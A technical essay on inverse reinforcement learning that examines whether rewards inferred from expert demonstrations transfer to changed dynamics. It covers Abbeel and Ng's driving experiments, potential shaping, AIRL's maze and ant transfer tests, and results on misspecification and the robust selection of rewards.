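| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.15 (middle lane) | 0.2340 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.04 (right lane) | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.03 (right verge) | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.00 | 0.0094 |

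On the whole, the learners match their teachers well. The careful ones almost never collide, the aggressive ones collide often, and each drives mostly where its teacher did.

The "nice" learner collides with other cars, though, in roughly one sample out of 10,000, or a tenth of a second every 17 minutes. Its teacher had no collisions but drove for only two minutes, or 1,200 samples. A driver with the learner's collision rate would also avoid collisions for that long nearly nine times in ten. The demonstration is therefore too short to distinguish a driver who never crashes from one who crashes occasionally, and on a real road that difference matters more than anything else in the table.

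The "nasty" learner matches its teacher least closely. It spends 32% of its time in the middle lane, against its teacher's 47%, and most of the difference goes to the right lane. On the printed features alone, it is more than three times as far from its teacher as any other learner. If the teacher's real aim had been to stay in the middle lane, this learner would have earned nearly a third less than the teacher. Because the aim was to hit cars, the learner did better than the teacher, with 14% more collision time. Anyone who watches the videos can tell which aim to check, but the algorithm doesn't have that information. The guarantee also doesn't cover an individual policy that a person picks.

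The middle-lane row gives a rough idea of the noise. Teacher and learner both spend all their time in the same lane at the same fixed speed, so neither makes any choice that could affect collisions. Yet their collision shares are 0.0600 and 0.0542. This gap of about a tenth must come from the traffic they happened to meet. (There is also an oddity in the two right-lane demonstrations. One has 847 samples in the right lane and 349 on the right verge, and the other has exactly the reverse. Abbeel and Ng do not explain this.)

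For 15 features, the theorem requires about 19,000 trajectories to guarantee, with 95% probability, a loss below a tenth of the largest possible total reward. The driving learner had only one trajectory, so the theory does little to explain its success. The projection version of the algorithm matched its teachers even more closely in Syed and Schapire's simulator, but that test used only three features.

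### What the driving weights would do elsewhere

Most of the printed weights have sensible signs. For example, the "nice" weights penalise collisions and driving on either verge, and they favour the right lane. The sizes of the weights are less convincing as a description of what the driver wanted.

| "Nice" weights | |
| --- | --- |
| Right lane | 0.0318 |
| Middle lane | 0.0078 |
| Left lane | 0.0077 |
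| Right verge | −0.0035 |
| Left verge | −0.0439 |
| Collision | −0.0767 |

The driver preferred the middle lane to the left lane, but the inferred weights for the two are practically equal. The weights also make the left verge about twelve times as bad as the right, although the driver's stated preferences did not distinguish between them. The driver used the right verge for 79 samples and the left verge for none, so the data contain no direct evidence of how the driver would weigh the left verge against anything else.

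Avoiding collisions was supposed to be the highest priority, but the published weights don't reflect that. A tenth of a second on the left verge instead of in the right lane lowers the reward by 0.0757, and a tenth of a second of collision lowers it by 0.0767. Two-tenths on the left verge would therefore be worse than one-tenth of contact with another car. The published table leaves out the weights for the other nine distances, so these figures don't show the full trade-off.

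In every row, the five lane weights add up to zero, apart from rounding, because the algorithm computes them from differences between lists of drivers' shares that each add up to 1. Each list adds up to 1 because the car is always in exactly one of the five positions. Adding 0.05 to all five weights would change no decision on this road, but it could on a road with an exit ramp, where none of the five features applies and the lane part of the reward is zero. Under the "nice" weights, the ramp would rank below all three lanes and above both verges, regardless of the driver's own preference.

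The clearest example is the middle-lane driver, who ignored other cars. The true weight on collisions should therefore be zero, but the algorithm assigned a small positive one, 0.0094. This is harmless in the simulator, because staying in the middle lane is worth 0.8126 per sample and no action lets the car hit more vehicles without leaving that lane. If the car could brake, however, two plans could both stay in the middle lane throughout while one hit more cars. Other things being equal, the learned reward would be higher for the plan with more collisions.

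### Which kind of novelty the learner faced

The learner faced situations it had not seen in both experiments. In the gridworld, it had to act from all 16,384 cells after seeing paths through a fraction of them. In the driving simulator, it encountered new traffic. Abbeel and Ng point out that replaying the expert's trajectory would fail on a highway because the traffic is different every time. Both experiments support the claim that planning with inferred weights can produce sensible behaviour in unfamiliar states, at least when the features are right and the dynamics are known.

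The dynamics stayed the same throughout the 2004 experiments. In the gridworld, moves failed 30% of the time for both expert and learner, and the simulated car kept its fixed speed and five actions. The experiments therefore tested imitation of an expert, which *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) separates from the "generalization" problem, in which the learner's environment has different dynamics or extra constraints.

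Abbeel and Ng's 2004 highway experiment did not apply weights learned on one road to another. Kathy Ge's slides for a University of Toronto course could suggest that it did, because they label the demonstration "Teacher in Training World" and "Learned Policy in Testing World". The slides also cover a later experiment in which a planner did apply weights from one car park to the map of another. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) later showed policies from Abbeel and Ng's method on a stretch of highway not used in training.

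In their introduction, Abbeel and Ng also call the reward the most "transferable" definition of a task, but they present this as a "presupposition" of reinforcement learning and a reason to try inferring rewards, not as a finding from their experiments.

The gridworld had a true reward, so the researchers could easily have tested transfer there. They could have raised the failure rate or walled off a region, planned again with the learned weights, and compared the result with the new best policy under the true reward. A transfer test on the motorway would have been hard to score, because there was no true reward from which to measure regret. The researchers had no particular reason to run either test, since they claimed only to match the expert.

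Even a learner that had matched the expert perfectly might well have done badly on such a test. Suppose two neighbouring regions have true weights of 0.5 and 0.3. From anywhere in the poorer region, the expert heads for the richer one, because it loses less reward by travelling a few steps than by staying put. The demonstrations then show the expert passing through the poorer region much as it would pass through a worthless one, so a learner can match this behaviour while giving the poorer region almost any low weight. If a wall later closes off the richer region, the best policy may be to stay in the poorer one, but the learner may pass through it instead.

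## The view that the reward can be recovered well enough to plan again elsewhere

A machine with a sufficiently accurate reward can plan again when the dynamics change, whereas a learner that matches the expert's features has no expert behaviour under the new dynamics to match. The main obstacle is that rewards differing only by potential shaping explain the expert's behaviour equally well when the expert has acted in only one environment.

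### Why shaping is harmless in one environment and harmful in another

A potential is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping changes the reward for each step from a state s to the next state s′:

shaped reward = original reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra terms cancel over a whole journey. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. This changes the value of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and also proved that no other added term is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the dynamics are unknown.

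Cao and colleagues note that the cancellation works under any dynamics, provided that s′ is the state the agent actually reaches. It can fail under new dynamics when the shaped reward is converted into a reward for actions by using the source dynamics to work out where each action leads.

Suppose an expert starts in state A and has two buttons, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. "Right" leads to state R, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever. "Left" leads to state L, where the expert stays forever. Neither A nor L gives any reward. The value of R is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so from A "right" is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and "left" is worth 0, and the expert presses "right".

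If each state's value is used as its potential, then Φ(A) = 9, Φ(L) = 0 and Φ(R) = 10. At A, the shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for "right" and 0 + 0 − 9 = −9 for "left". Every step in L or R has a shaped reward of 0. These shaped rewards are the values of the advantage function, Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much worse each action is than the best one. The advantage function, used as a reward, explains the expert's behaviour perfectly.

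Then someone swaps the controls, so that "right" leads to L and "left" leads to R.

| Reward used for planning | Value of "right" (now leads to L) | Value of "left" (now leads to R) | Choice | True reward earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advantage, stored for each action | 0 | −9 | "Right" | 0 |
| Shaped reward with the actual next state | −9 | 0 | "Left" | 9 |
| True state-only reward | 0 | 9 | "Left" | 9 |

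The machine that plans with the stored advantages had no regret before the swap. After the swap it still presses "right", ends in L and earns 0, the lowest return any policy could get, when 9 was available.

An IRL method can easily end up with this reward. For an entropy-regularised expert, it is the advantage, λ log π(a|s), which favours whatever the expert already does. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic expert, who looks only at the immediate reward. Under that assumption, the expert's only reason to press "right" is that the action is rewarding in itself.

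### Allowing only rewards for states

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making the learned reward depend only on the state. In the example, such a reward can't depend on which button is pressed, so only a difference in reward between L and R can explain the expert's choice. If the expert is entropy-regularised with λ = 1, the odds of "right" over "left" are e⁹ to 1, and the reward per step must be exactly 1 higher in R than in L. After the swap, a machine that plans with this reward presses "left" and earns 9.

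The general argument takes a few lines. Suppose that the true reward and the learned reward are both state-only and produce the same policy. They can then differ only by shaping, with some potential f:

learned reward(s) = true reward(s) + γ × (average of f over the next states) − f(s)

Neither reward depends on the action, so the average of f over the next states can't depend on the action either. If this can hold in every state only when f is constant, then the learned reward is the true reward plus a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change any decision under any dynamics.

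To guarantee this, Fu and colleagues require the decomposability condition, which holds when all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If each action in a given state has only one possible result, linked states must have the same f, so f is constant when the condition holds.

The earlier junction example fails this condition. The junction can lead to the first stretch of motorway or the first stretch of back road, so those two are linked. But each later stretch follows from only one other and isn't linked to anything. A reward of +10 for being on the first motorway stretch, and zero everywhere else, is state-only and still predicts the motorway on 88 trips in 100. During the roadworks, planning with this reward sends the car on to the motorway, for a regret of 20 minutes. So a state-only reward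 can be as misleading as a reward for actions if the expert had too few choices.

Fu and colleagues mention that letting the agent stay put in each state can satisfy the condition. If the driver could stop on any stretch of road, an observer could infer the penalty for spending a minute there from how rarely the driver stops.

Fu and colleagues also state their theorem for random dynamics, but linking is not enough there. Suppose a lottery picks the next state whatever the agent does. Every state is then linked to every other, yet the expert has no reason to prefer any action, so the behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. The proof goes from equal averages of f to equal values of f, which is valid only if each action's outcome is certain. Cao and colleagues found a condition that also covers random dynamics. As Rolland and colleagues state it, one subtracts every other action's transition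 table from that of one chosen action and stacks the differences. The rank of the stack, meaning the number of independent rows, must be one less than the number of states. In the lottery, all the differences are zero, so the rank is zero.

A second theorem in the 2017 paper states the converse, that a learned reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must be state-only. If the true reward is state-only, this is easy to see for learned rewards that depend on states and actions. Under dynamics where every action leads to the same next state, the true reward makes all actions equally good, so the learned reward must too. The theorem as stated also covers rewards that depend on the next state. That is too broad, because shaping with the actual next state doesn't change the optimal policy under any dynamics.

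### How adversarial IRL separates the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm for large problems with unknown dynamics, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert and not from the policy:

D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / ( exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s) )

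f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the learned reward, h is a learned potential, and f is now the sum of the reward and the shaping term. Training repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust g and h so that D separates the expert's steps from the policy's more reliably.
3. Give each step the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s).
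4. Improve the policy with this reward, using any reinforcement learning method.

If training succeeds, the policy behaves exactly like the expert. The discriminator can then do no better than chance, so D is 1/2 everywhere and exp f equals π(a|s). This makes f equal to log π(a|s), which is again the advantage function. Without the split into g and h, the algorithm would return the same reward that failed in the swapped-controls example.

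When the learned reward is split into g and h, h can absorb the shaping. In that example, setting g to the true reward and h to the values of A, L and R (9, 0 and 10) reproduces the advantages of 0 and −9. The user then discards h and plans with g. Fu and colleagues prove that g must equal the true reward plus a constant if each action has a deterministic result, the states are linked, and the true reward depends only on the state.

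Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method with a similar structure, also ends with a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere, but it has no separate reward term, so it produces only a copied policy. AIRL needs an expert with some randomness because the proof derives the advantages from the expert's probabilities. The software library imitation includes AIRL, and its documentation page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* lists a stochastic expert as a requirement.

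### The maze and the ant

Unlike Abbeel and Ng in 2004, Fu and colleagues tested transfer directly. They trained each expert on a known reward, hid that reward from the IRL algorithm, and then used the learned reward to train a new policy in a changed environment.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" first tests its method, AIRL, on randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions, in which only one state gives a reward. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When it could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped version of the true reward.

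In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it to go round on the left during training, and was then moved so that it had to go round on the right. The third test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so that it needed a different gait. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

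| What the new policy was based on | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward closed 98% of the performance gap between the copied policy and a policy optimised for the true reward. The reward that could depend on actions did no better than the copied policy, because it rewarded the agent for taking the old path, which the wall now blocked. The same failure occurred in the smaller swapped-controls problem.

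The ant is a less complete success. With the state-only reward, it turned to face the direction of travel and crawled forwards on its hind legs, scoring 130.3, while the copied policy failed to move forwards at all and scored −58.8. The learned reward had clearly kept part of the aim. But the ant's score was only 41% of the 315.5 that the same training method achieved with the true reward.

The restriction to states was not enough by itself. Fu and colleagues applied it to an older adversarial method that scores whole trajectories, and that method got −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 with the ant. It performed poorly even on the original tasks. Another design choice may have helped AIRL. In the maze and ant tests, g was a linear function of the state and h was a small neural network, so g could represent little shaping.

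### Later attempts at the same tests

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) reported in *f-IRL* that AIRL did poorly "even after tremendous tuning". With no change of environment, it earned practically none of the expert's score on three of four standard simulated robots and 19% on the fourth. Their own method compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state, and adjusts a state-only reward to close the gap. It scored 141.1 with the disabled ant, while an older method, maximum entropy IRL, scored 145.5.

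Ni and colleagues list 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward. These are exactly the 2017 figures, so their ant comparison does not appear to be a new test of AIRL. (For the copied policy they list −29.9, which is the 2017 figure for the maze.) Even so, three different methods all scored between 130 and 146, less than half the score for the true reward, so the shortfall is unlikely to be specific to AIRL.

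One possible explanation is that the learned rewards were good but the training was poor. Ni and colleagues had rebuilt AIRL around soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method that reuses data from earlier policies. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that SAC should be used to plan with the reward but not to learn it, because the reused data make training less stable. They therefore learned the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only data from the current policy, and switched to SAC in the target environment.

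Zhang and colleagues repeated the maze and ant tests and added a harder target maze, a second source maze and an ant with legs twice the normal length. In all five cases, their combination came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, and using PPO in both environments worked well only in the original maze test. So at least part of the ant's shortfall in earlier work probably came from training in the target environment, and the learned reward may have been better than the score of 130.3 suggests.

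Their theory is less convincing than their experiments. They replace the decomposability condition with a condition on how the expert moves between states, and show that it holds for nearly all large random environments. But the condition can hold even when actions change nothing, as in the lottery, and then no method could recover the reward.

### What if the expert cares about actions?

All of these tests use a reward that depends only on the state, or treat it as if it did. People's preferences often depend on the action too. A driver may dislike braking hard, whatever the braking leads to, and a designer may want a robot to save energy.

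The example with two buttons shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that L and R both give zero reward, but the "left" button is stiff, and pressing it gives the expert a reward of −9. The expert behaves the same as before, with odds of e⁹ to 1 for "right". A state-only method again infers that R gives 1 more reward per step than L. After the swap it therefore recommends "left", with a reward of −9, although the expert would prefer "right", with a reward of 0. The advantage reward, which failed badly before, now gives the correct answer. No observation in the source environment can distinguish the two experts, so the choice between the two rewards depends entirely on the assumption.

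The 2017 paper contains a hint of this problem. Fu and colleagues also ran AIRL on a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, without changing the environment. AIRL scored 1839.8 when the reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could depend only on the state, while the expert scored 1811.2. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but standard rewards for this task include a penalty for effort, which a state-only reward may not capture. The restriction lowered the score much less on the other three robots.

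Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tried to drop the restriction. Their method, DARL, lets the reward depend on actions but makes it hard for the reward to encode which states those actions lead to. It compresses the state and the action separately before passing them to the discriminator, and penalises information about the next state in the compressed version.

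DARL also deals with a separate problem, forgetting. Near the end of training, a discriminator has been trained on mostly good behaviour for a long time. When Luo and colleagues tested discriminators from a GAIL run on the half-cheetah, the final ones gave higher rewards to poor behaviour than to good behaviour. A new policy starts out poor, so such a reward can train it in the wrong direction from the beginning. DARL averages the rewards from discriminators saved throughout training. Fu and colleagues had already run into the same problem and tried to reduce it by mixing in samples from the previous 20 rounds.

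Luo and colleagues then changed the gravity for four simulated robots, drawing values between about half and nearly twice the Earth's. They trained new policies on each learned reward and counted how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether an update had made the policy better or worse. DARL's reward agreed with the true reward on 91% to 94% of updates, and the state-only AIRL reward on 29% to 61%. Random guessing would agree on about half. Policies trained on DARL's reward scored nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward.

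This is strong evidence that a reward can depend on actions and still transfer, at least when the change is in gravity. But it doesn't remove the ambiguity of the stiff button. The action at A determines the next state, so DARL's penalty would push the method to ignore the action and explain the choice by the states, which is a milder version of the state-only assumption. The results also depended on the size of the penalty. If it was too small, the reward still encoded the dynamics, and if it was too large, the method lost information it needed.

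### Watching the expert under several dynamics

One could instead observe the expert after the swap. An expert who wants to be in R now presses "left", while one who dislikes the stiff button keeps pressing "right". Under the advantage reward, the odds favour "right" by about 8,100 to 1, so a single press of "left" practically rules that reward out.

The same approach works at the junction, where the state-only restriction failed. Suppose the observer watches the driver both in normal traffic and during the roadworks, when the motorway takes 50 minutes and the back road 30. During the roadworks, a driver who cares about minutes, with λ = 5 as before, takes the back road on about 98 trips in 100. A driver who simply likes turning on to the motorway still takes the motorway on 88.

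Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a learner that can choose the environments and watch an optimal expert in each. This learner recovers the reward up to a constant, according to Rolland and colleagues' summary of the result. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough if their dynamics differ sufficiently. One environment is sometimes enough if the expert acts in it with two different discount factors.

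The reasoning extends the formula for all the rewards that fit one policy. Each environment gives its own version of the formula, with its own policy, discount factor and unknown values. The expert has the same reward in both, so the two versions must agree for every state and action:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ × (average of v₁ over the next states in environment 1)
= λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ × (average of v₂ over the next states in environment 2)

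With n states and k actions, this gives n × k equations in 2n unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂ at each state. Adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour, so at least one degree of freedom always remains. Rolland and colleagues proved that one can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if no other degree of freedom remains, which means that the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1. The matrix depends only on the dynamics and discount factors, so one can check its rank before observing any behaviour.

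They checked it on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and found the required rank of 35 every time. In a gridworld with 100 cells, they used two experts, whose moves went astray 20% and 40% of the time respectively. They recovered the true reward up to a constant, even though it depended on the action. So two environments remove the need to assume that the expert cares only about states.

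The two-button example has three states, so the required rank is 5, but the actual rank is 4. Watching the expert before and after the swap shows that the reward in R is 1 higher than in L and that neither button is stiff. It doesn't show how the reward in A compares with those in L and R, because the agent leaves A after one step whatever it does. For instance, a reward of 2 per step in A fits everything the expert did in both environments.

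### When partial knowledge of the reward is enough

The unknown reward for A doesn't matter if a third set of controls still leads from A to L or R, even at random, because every reward that fits the first two environments then gives the same policy in the third. It can matter if the new controls include a button for waiting in A. A machine that assigns A a reward of 2 per step will wait there for ever, because it calculates a total of 20 for waiting and only 2 + 9 = 11 for leaving for R. The true total for waiting is 0, and the machine's regret is 9.

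Rolland and colleagues turn this into a general test. The rewards inferred from two environments are good enough for planning in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not narrow them down further. The test again compares ranks, and it is easier to pass than the test for recovering the reward fully.

Full recovery of the reward is sometimes impossible. If part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, as the weather does, then no number of experts can reveal the whole reward. A driver may love sunshine, but no driving decision affects the weather, so the preference never shows in the driver's behaviour. Not knowing this preference does no harm when planning in the target environment, as long as the driver can't control the weather there either.

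In a gridworld where wind pushed the agent, Rolland and colleagues found that each additional expert up to the fourth narrowed down the reward, and a fifth added nothing. The reward was still not unique, but planning with it gave the best policy for wind patterns that none of the experts had faced. They also tested a model from economics, in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 required for full recovery. The inferred reward still passed the test for a third environment, where the random shocks to productivity were 15 times as large as in the more volatile of the first two.

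These are the best guarantees available for planning again elsewhere, but they rest on demanding assumptions. The observer must know the dynamics and the experts' exact action probabilities, since small errors can change a rank. All the experts must share one reward, and the formula for how they choose actions must be right. Rolland and colleagues show that this formula need not use entropy.

Recovering the reward also requires an expert who has acted under different dynamics. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert in an environment that changes over time, provided the expert adapts. A driver who passes the junction every day before and during the roadworks would be ideal. But in the first week, before hearing about the delays, that driver would still take the motorway on 88 trips in 100, and an observer who assumed the driver knew about them would conclude that the driver likes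 motorways.

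## The view that no single inferred reward should be trusted in new conditions

An observer who wrongly assumes that a driver knows about roadworks can infer the wrong reward, even if the observer's mathematics is right. This is a typical problem for anyone who plans with an inferred reward. Skalse and Abate think some false beliefs of this kind are unavoidable, because nobody will ever have a fully correct model of how people act on their preferences. They also prove that even a correct model does not rule out rewards that lead to opposite behaviour in a new environment.

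### Everything that fits the behaviour

The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the expert would have behaved as observed, so its contents depend on the assumed model of the expert. For the three most common models, every reward in the set has the form

R(s,a) = v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states) + A(s,a)

The function v, the part that potential shaping changes, can be anything. How much the behaviour reveals about the action's advantage, A(s,a), depends on the model.

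| Assumed expert | A(s,a) |
| --- | --- |
| Entropy-regularised | λ log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | β log( π(a\|s) / probability of the likeliest action in s ) |
| Optimal | 0 for actions the expert takes, any number up to 0 for the others |

A Boltzmann-rational expert also favours better actions, with β setting the amount of randomness, but judges each action as if every later choice will be perfect. An entropy-regularised expert accounts for randomness in its later choices. In a maze with 49 cells and five actions, the feasible set of rewards has 49 dimensions under either of these models and 245 if the expert is assumed to be optimal. The rewards of states the expert never visits can take any value.

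Skalse and Abate measure how much this matters using a distance between rewards that reflects behaviour. They first remove differences that have no effect in a given environment, such as those due to shaping. They then scale each reward to length 1 and take half the distance between the two. Two rewards at distance 0 rank all policies in the same order, and two at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders. The distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret.

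In the source environment, any feasible reward can be used if the expert is entropy-regularised or Boltzmann-rational, because all feasible rewards are then at distance 0 from each other. If the expert is optimal and uses every optimal action, all feasible rewards have the same best policies, though they may rank other policies differently.

### A slippery floor and a dry one

Skalse and Abate illustrate how much a change of environment matters with a grid whose edges wrap round, so an agent leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. In the source environment, the floor is slippery. An agent that chooses "right" moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3, and the other three directions work the same way. In the target environment, the floor is dry and the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

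The reward depends on which way the agent actually moves. The example needs two rewards that agree on the slippery floor and are opposites on the dry one, and these numbers work:

| Actual move | First reward | Second reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, "right" earns (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 on average under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. "Left" earns −1 under both, and "up" and "down" earn 0. The expert therefore behaves identically with either reward, and no number of demonstrations there can show which is the true one. On the dry floor, "right" earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. If the first is the true one and a machine plans with the second, it walks left forever. With γ = 0.9 it earns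 −10, when it could have earned 10.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics differ at all, even in a single state, the feasible set contains rewards at the maximum distance of 1 from each other in the target. This holds whatever the expert did. So whichever feasible reward the observer picks, another feasible reward is at least about half the maximum distance away.

The result can be this strong because the theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards. In the example, suppose the floor is only slightly slippery, so that the agent slips diagonally once in 100 moves. For the second reward to fit, a diagonal move to the right must now earn 199 instead of 2, since 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1. The smaller the change in dynamics, the more extreme the misleading reward has to be.

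The example also relies on a reward that depends on the next state. If the reward could depend only on the state and the action, both versions would give a reward of 1 for pressing "right", and the ambiguity would disappear. Shaping can still cause problems in that case, as the swapped controls in the previous section show. The result that two environments can be enough to recover a reward also depends on this restriction. Without it, a maze with 49 cells and five actions has 49 × 5 × 49 = 12,005 unknown rewards, if any cell can follow any other. Each environment provides only 196 numbers, so the observer would need to watch experts under at least 61 different dynamics.

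Shaping that uses the actual next state is harmless under any change of dynamics, but a changed discount factor can still cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that can go from a starting state to a final state either directly or through a middle state. Add 90 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, the change is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the expert's behaviour stays the same. With γ = 0.95, it is worth 90 − 95 = −5. If the detour is better by 2 under the original reward, it is worse by 3 under the altered one, and a machine using the altered reward goes directly. Larger bonuses and penalties would have the same effect for a smaller change in γ.

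### Which false assumptions do no harm

So far the observer has known exactly how the expert chooses. In their work on misspecification, Skalse and Abate let the observer assume one model while the expert follows another. They count the false assumption as tolerable if every reward the observer might infer is equivalent to the true one. "Equivalent" can mean that they rank all policies in the same order or, less strictly, that they have the same best policies.

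| Assumed expert | Departures that leave the full ranking correct | Departures that leave the best policies correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong amount of randomness | Any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Entropy-regularised | Wrong amount of randomness | Wrong amount of randomness, and others that are hard to describe simply |

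For example, mistaking λ = 5 for λ = 15 at the junction is harmless, because −1 and −3 per minute produce the same ranking of routes. If the user only wants the best policy, the Boltzmann-rational model still works when the expert's mistakes follow almost any other pattern, provided that the best action is the most common one in every state. People with bad habits violate this condition, because they usually choose the wrong action in at least one state.

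The table applies only when the reward is used in the source environment and the observer knows the dynamics and the discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three models, if there is any error in the dynamics or the discount factor, however small, nobody can guarantee that the inferred reward is closer than 0.5 to the true one. A distance of 0.5 is already large on this scale.

For example, an expert with γ = 0.9 may give up 89 units of reward now to receive 100 at the next step. The trade is worth 0.9 × 100 − 89 = 1, and the expert's choices show a preference of that size. An observer who knows the immediate loss but assumes γ = 0.95 infers a later reward of 90/0.95, or about 94.7. A machine that plans with this inferred reward and the correct discount factor values the trade at 0.9 × 94.7 − 89, or about −3.7, and refuses it. An error of only about 5% in the later reward reverses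 the decision because the trade's value is a small difference between two large amounts.

This is a serious problem for inferring rewards from human behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite a long line of psychological research suggesting that people do not discount at a constant rate, whereas all three models assume that they do. The problem also arises in artificial settings, where researchers often choose the discount factor γ rather arbitrarily, and it can be hard to work out afterwards which value produced a given policy.

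Small errors in the recorded behaviour can also make the inferred reward badly wrong, but the proof of this is less worrying because it relies on experts who are almost indifferent between their options. A driver who takes the motorway on 51 trips in 100 can easily appear to have the opposite preference in a sample of recordings. Skalse and Abate accept that such experts may be rare. They also show that ruling out small rewards is not enough to solve the problem, because shaping can make a reward large without making the expert any less indifferent.

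### Learning the expert's habits, and guessing the expert's options

One alternative to assuming a simple model of people, which may be wrong, is to learn the model from data too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied a learner that infers both the reward and the model of behaviour from a single stream of data. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, such a learner always has degenerate solutions available, even if it looks for the simplest overall explanation.

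The driver at the junction takes the motorway on 88 trips in 100, which fits a reward of −1 per minute and λ = 5. It fits equally well if the driver loves spending time on the road, with a reward of +1 per minute, but tends to choose the worse option, with λ = −5. Or the driver may want nothing and take the motorway 88% of the time out of habit. None of these explanations is much more complicated than the others. Yet a machine that plans with +1 per minute takes the longest route, which is the back road in normal traffic and the motorway during the roadworks. To rule out that reward, the observer has to assume from the start that people tend to choose what they want.

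Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied a more mundane mistake, in which the observer is wrong about which options the expert had. Skalse and Abate cite the paper as finding that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

Suppose the observer has a correct model of how the driver chooses and an accurate record of every trip, but the observer's map of the junction shows a third route, a ten-minute tunnel that closed months ago. The observer assumes that the driver cares only about minutes and looks for the reward per minute that best explains the choices. A driver who did not care about time would take each of the three routes equally often and average (10 + 20 + 30)/3 = 20 minutes. The real driver averages 21.2 minutes. The observer therefore infers that the driver slightly enjoys spending time on the road, and a car that plans with this reward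 will look for the slowest route.

### Planning for the worst feasible reward

Instead of trusting a single reward, Skalse and Abate suggest checking inferred rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and planning as if the reward might be wrong. Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli make the last suggestion precise with two methods that account for the whole feasible set.

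The first is robust selection, from Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The true reward is somewhere in the feasible set, so a policy's true regret in the target can't be larger than its regret under the least favourable reward in the set. They propose choosing the policy for which this worst case is smallest:

chosen policy = the π that minimises [ max over feasible R of the regret of π under R in the target ]

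If the worst case that remains is too large, the demonstrations contain too little information for the intended use, and the user should collect more or accept a weaker guarantee. Each new demonstration or stated preference adds a constraint that can only shrink the feasible set.

For planning under new dynamics, this worst-case approach is so far more a definition than a working tool. The worst case is infinite unless the user limits the size of rewards, and even then it is hard to find in general. The paper's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves an easier problem: estimating how much more valuable one given policy is to the expert than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value, M and m, across all feasible rewards and returns their midpoint, (M + m)/2, which is at most (M − m)/2 from the true difference.

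Lazzati and Metelli tried this on a small simulated road with three lanes and three kinds of object. A person valued the objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and preferred always steering right to always steering left by 0.39. The algorithm received six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons. Under the rewards consistent with that feedback, the difference between the two policies ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. Picking one of those rewards arbitrarily could have given an error of up to 1.64.

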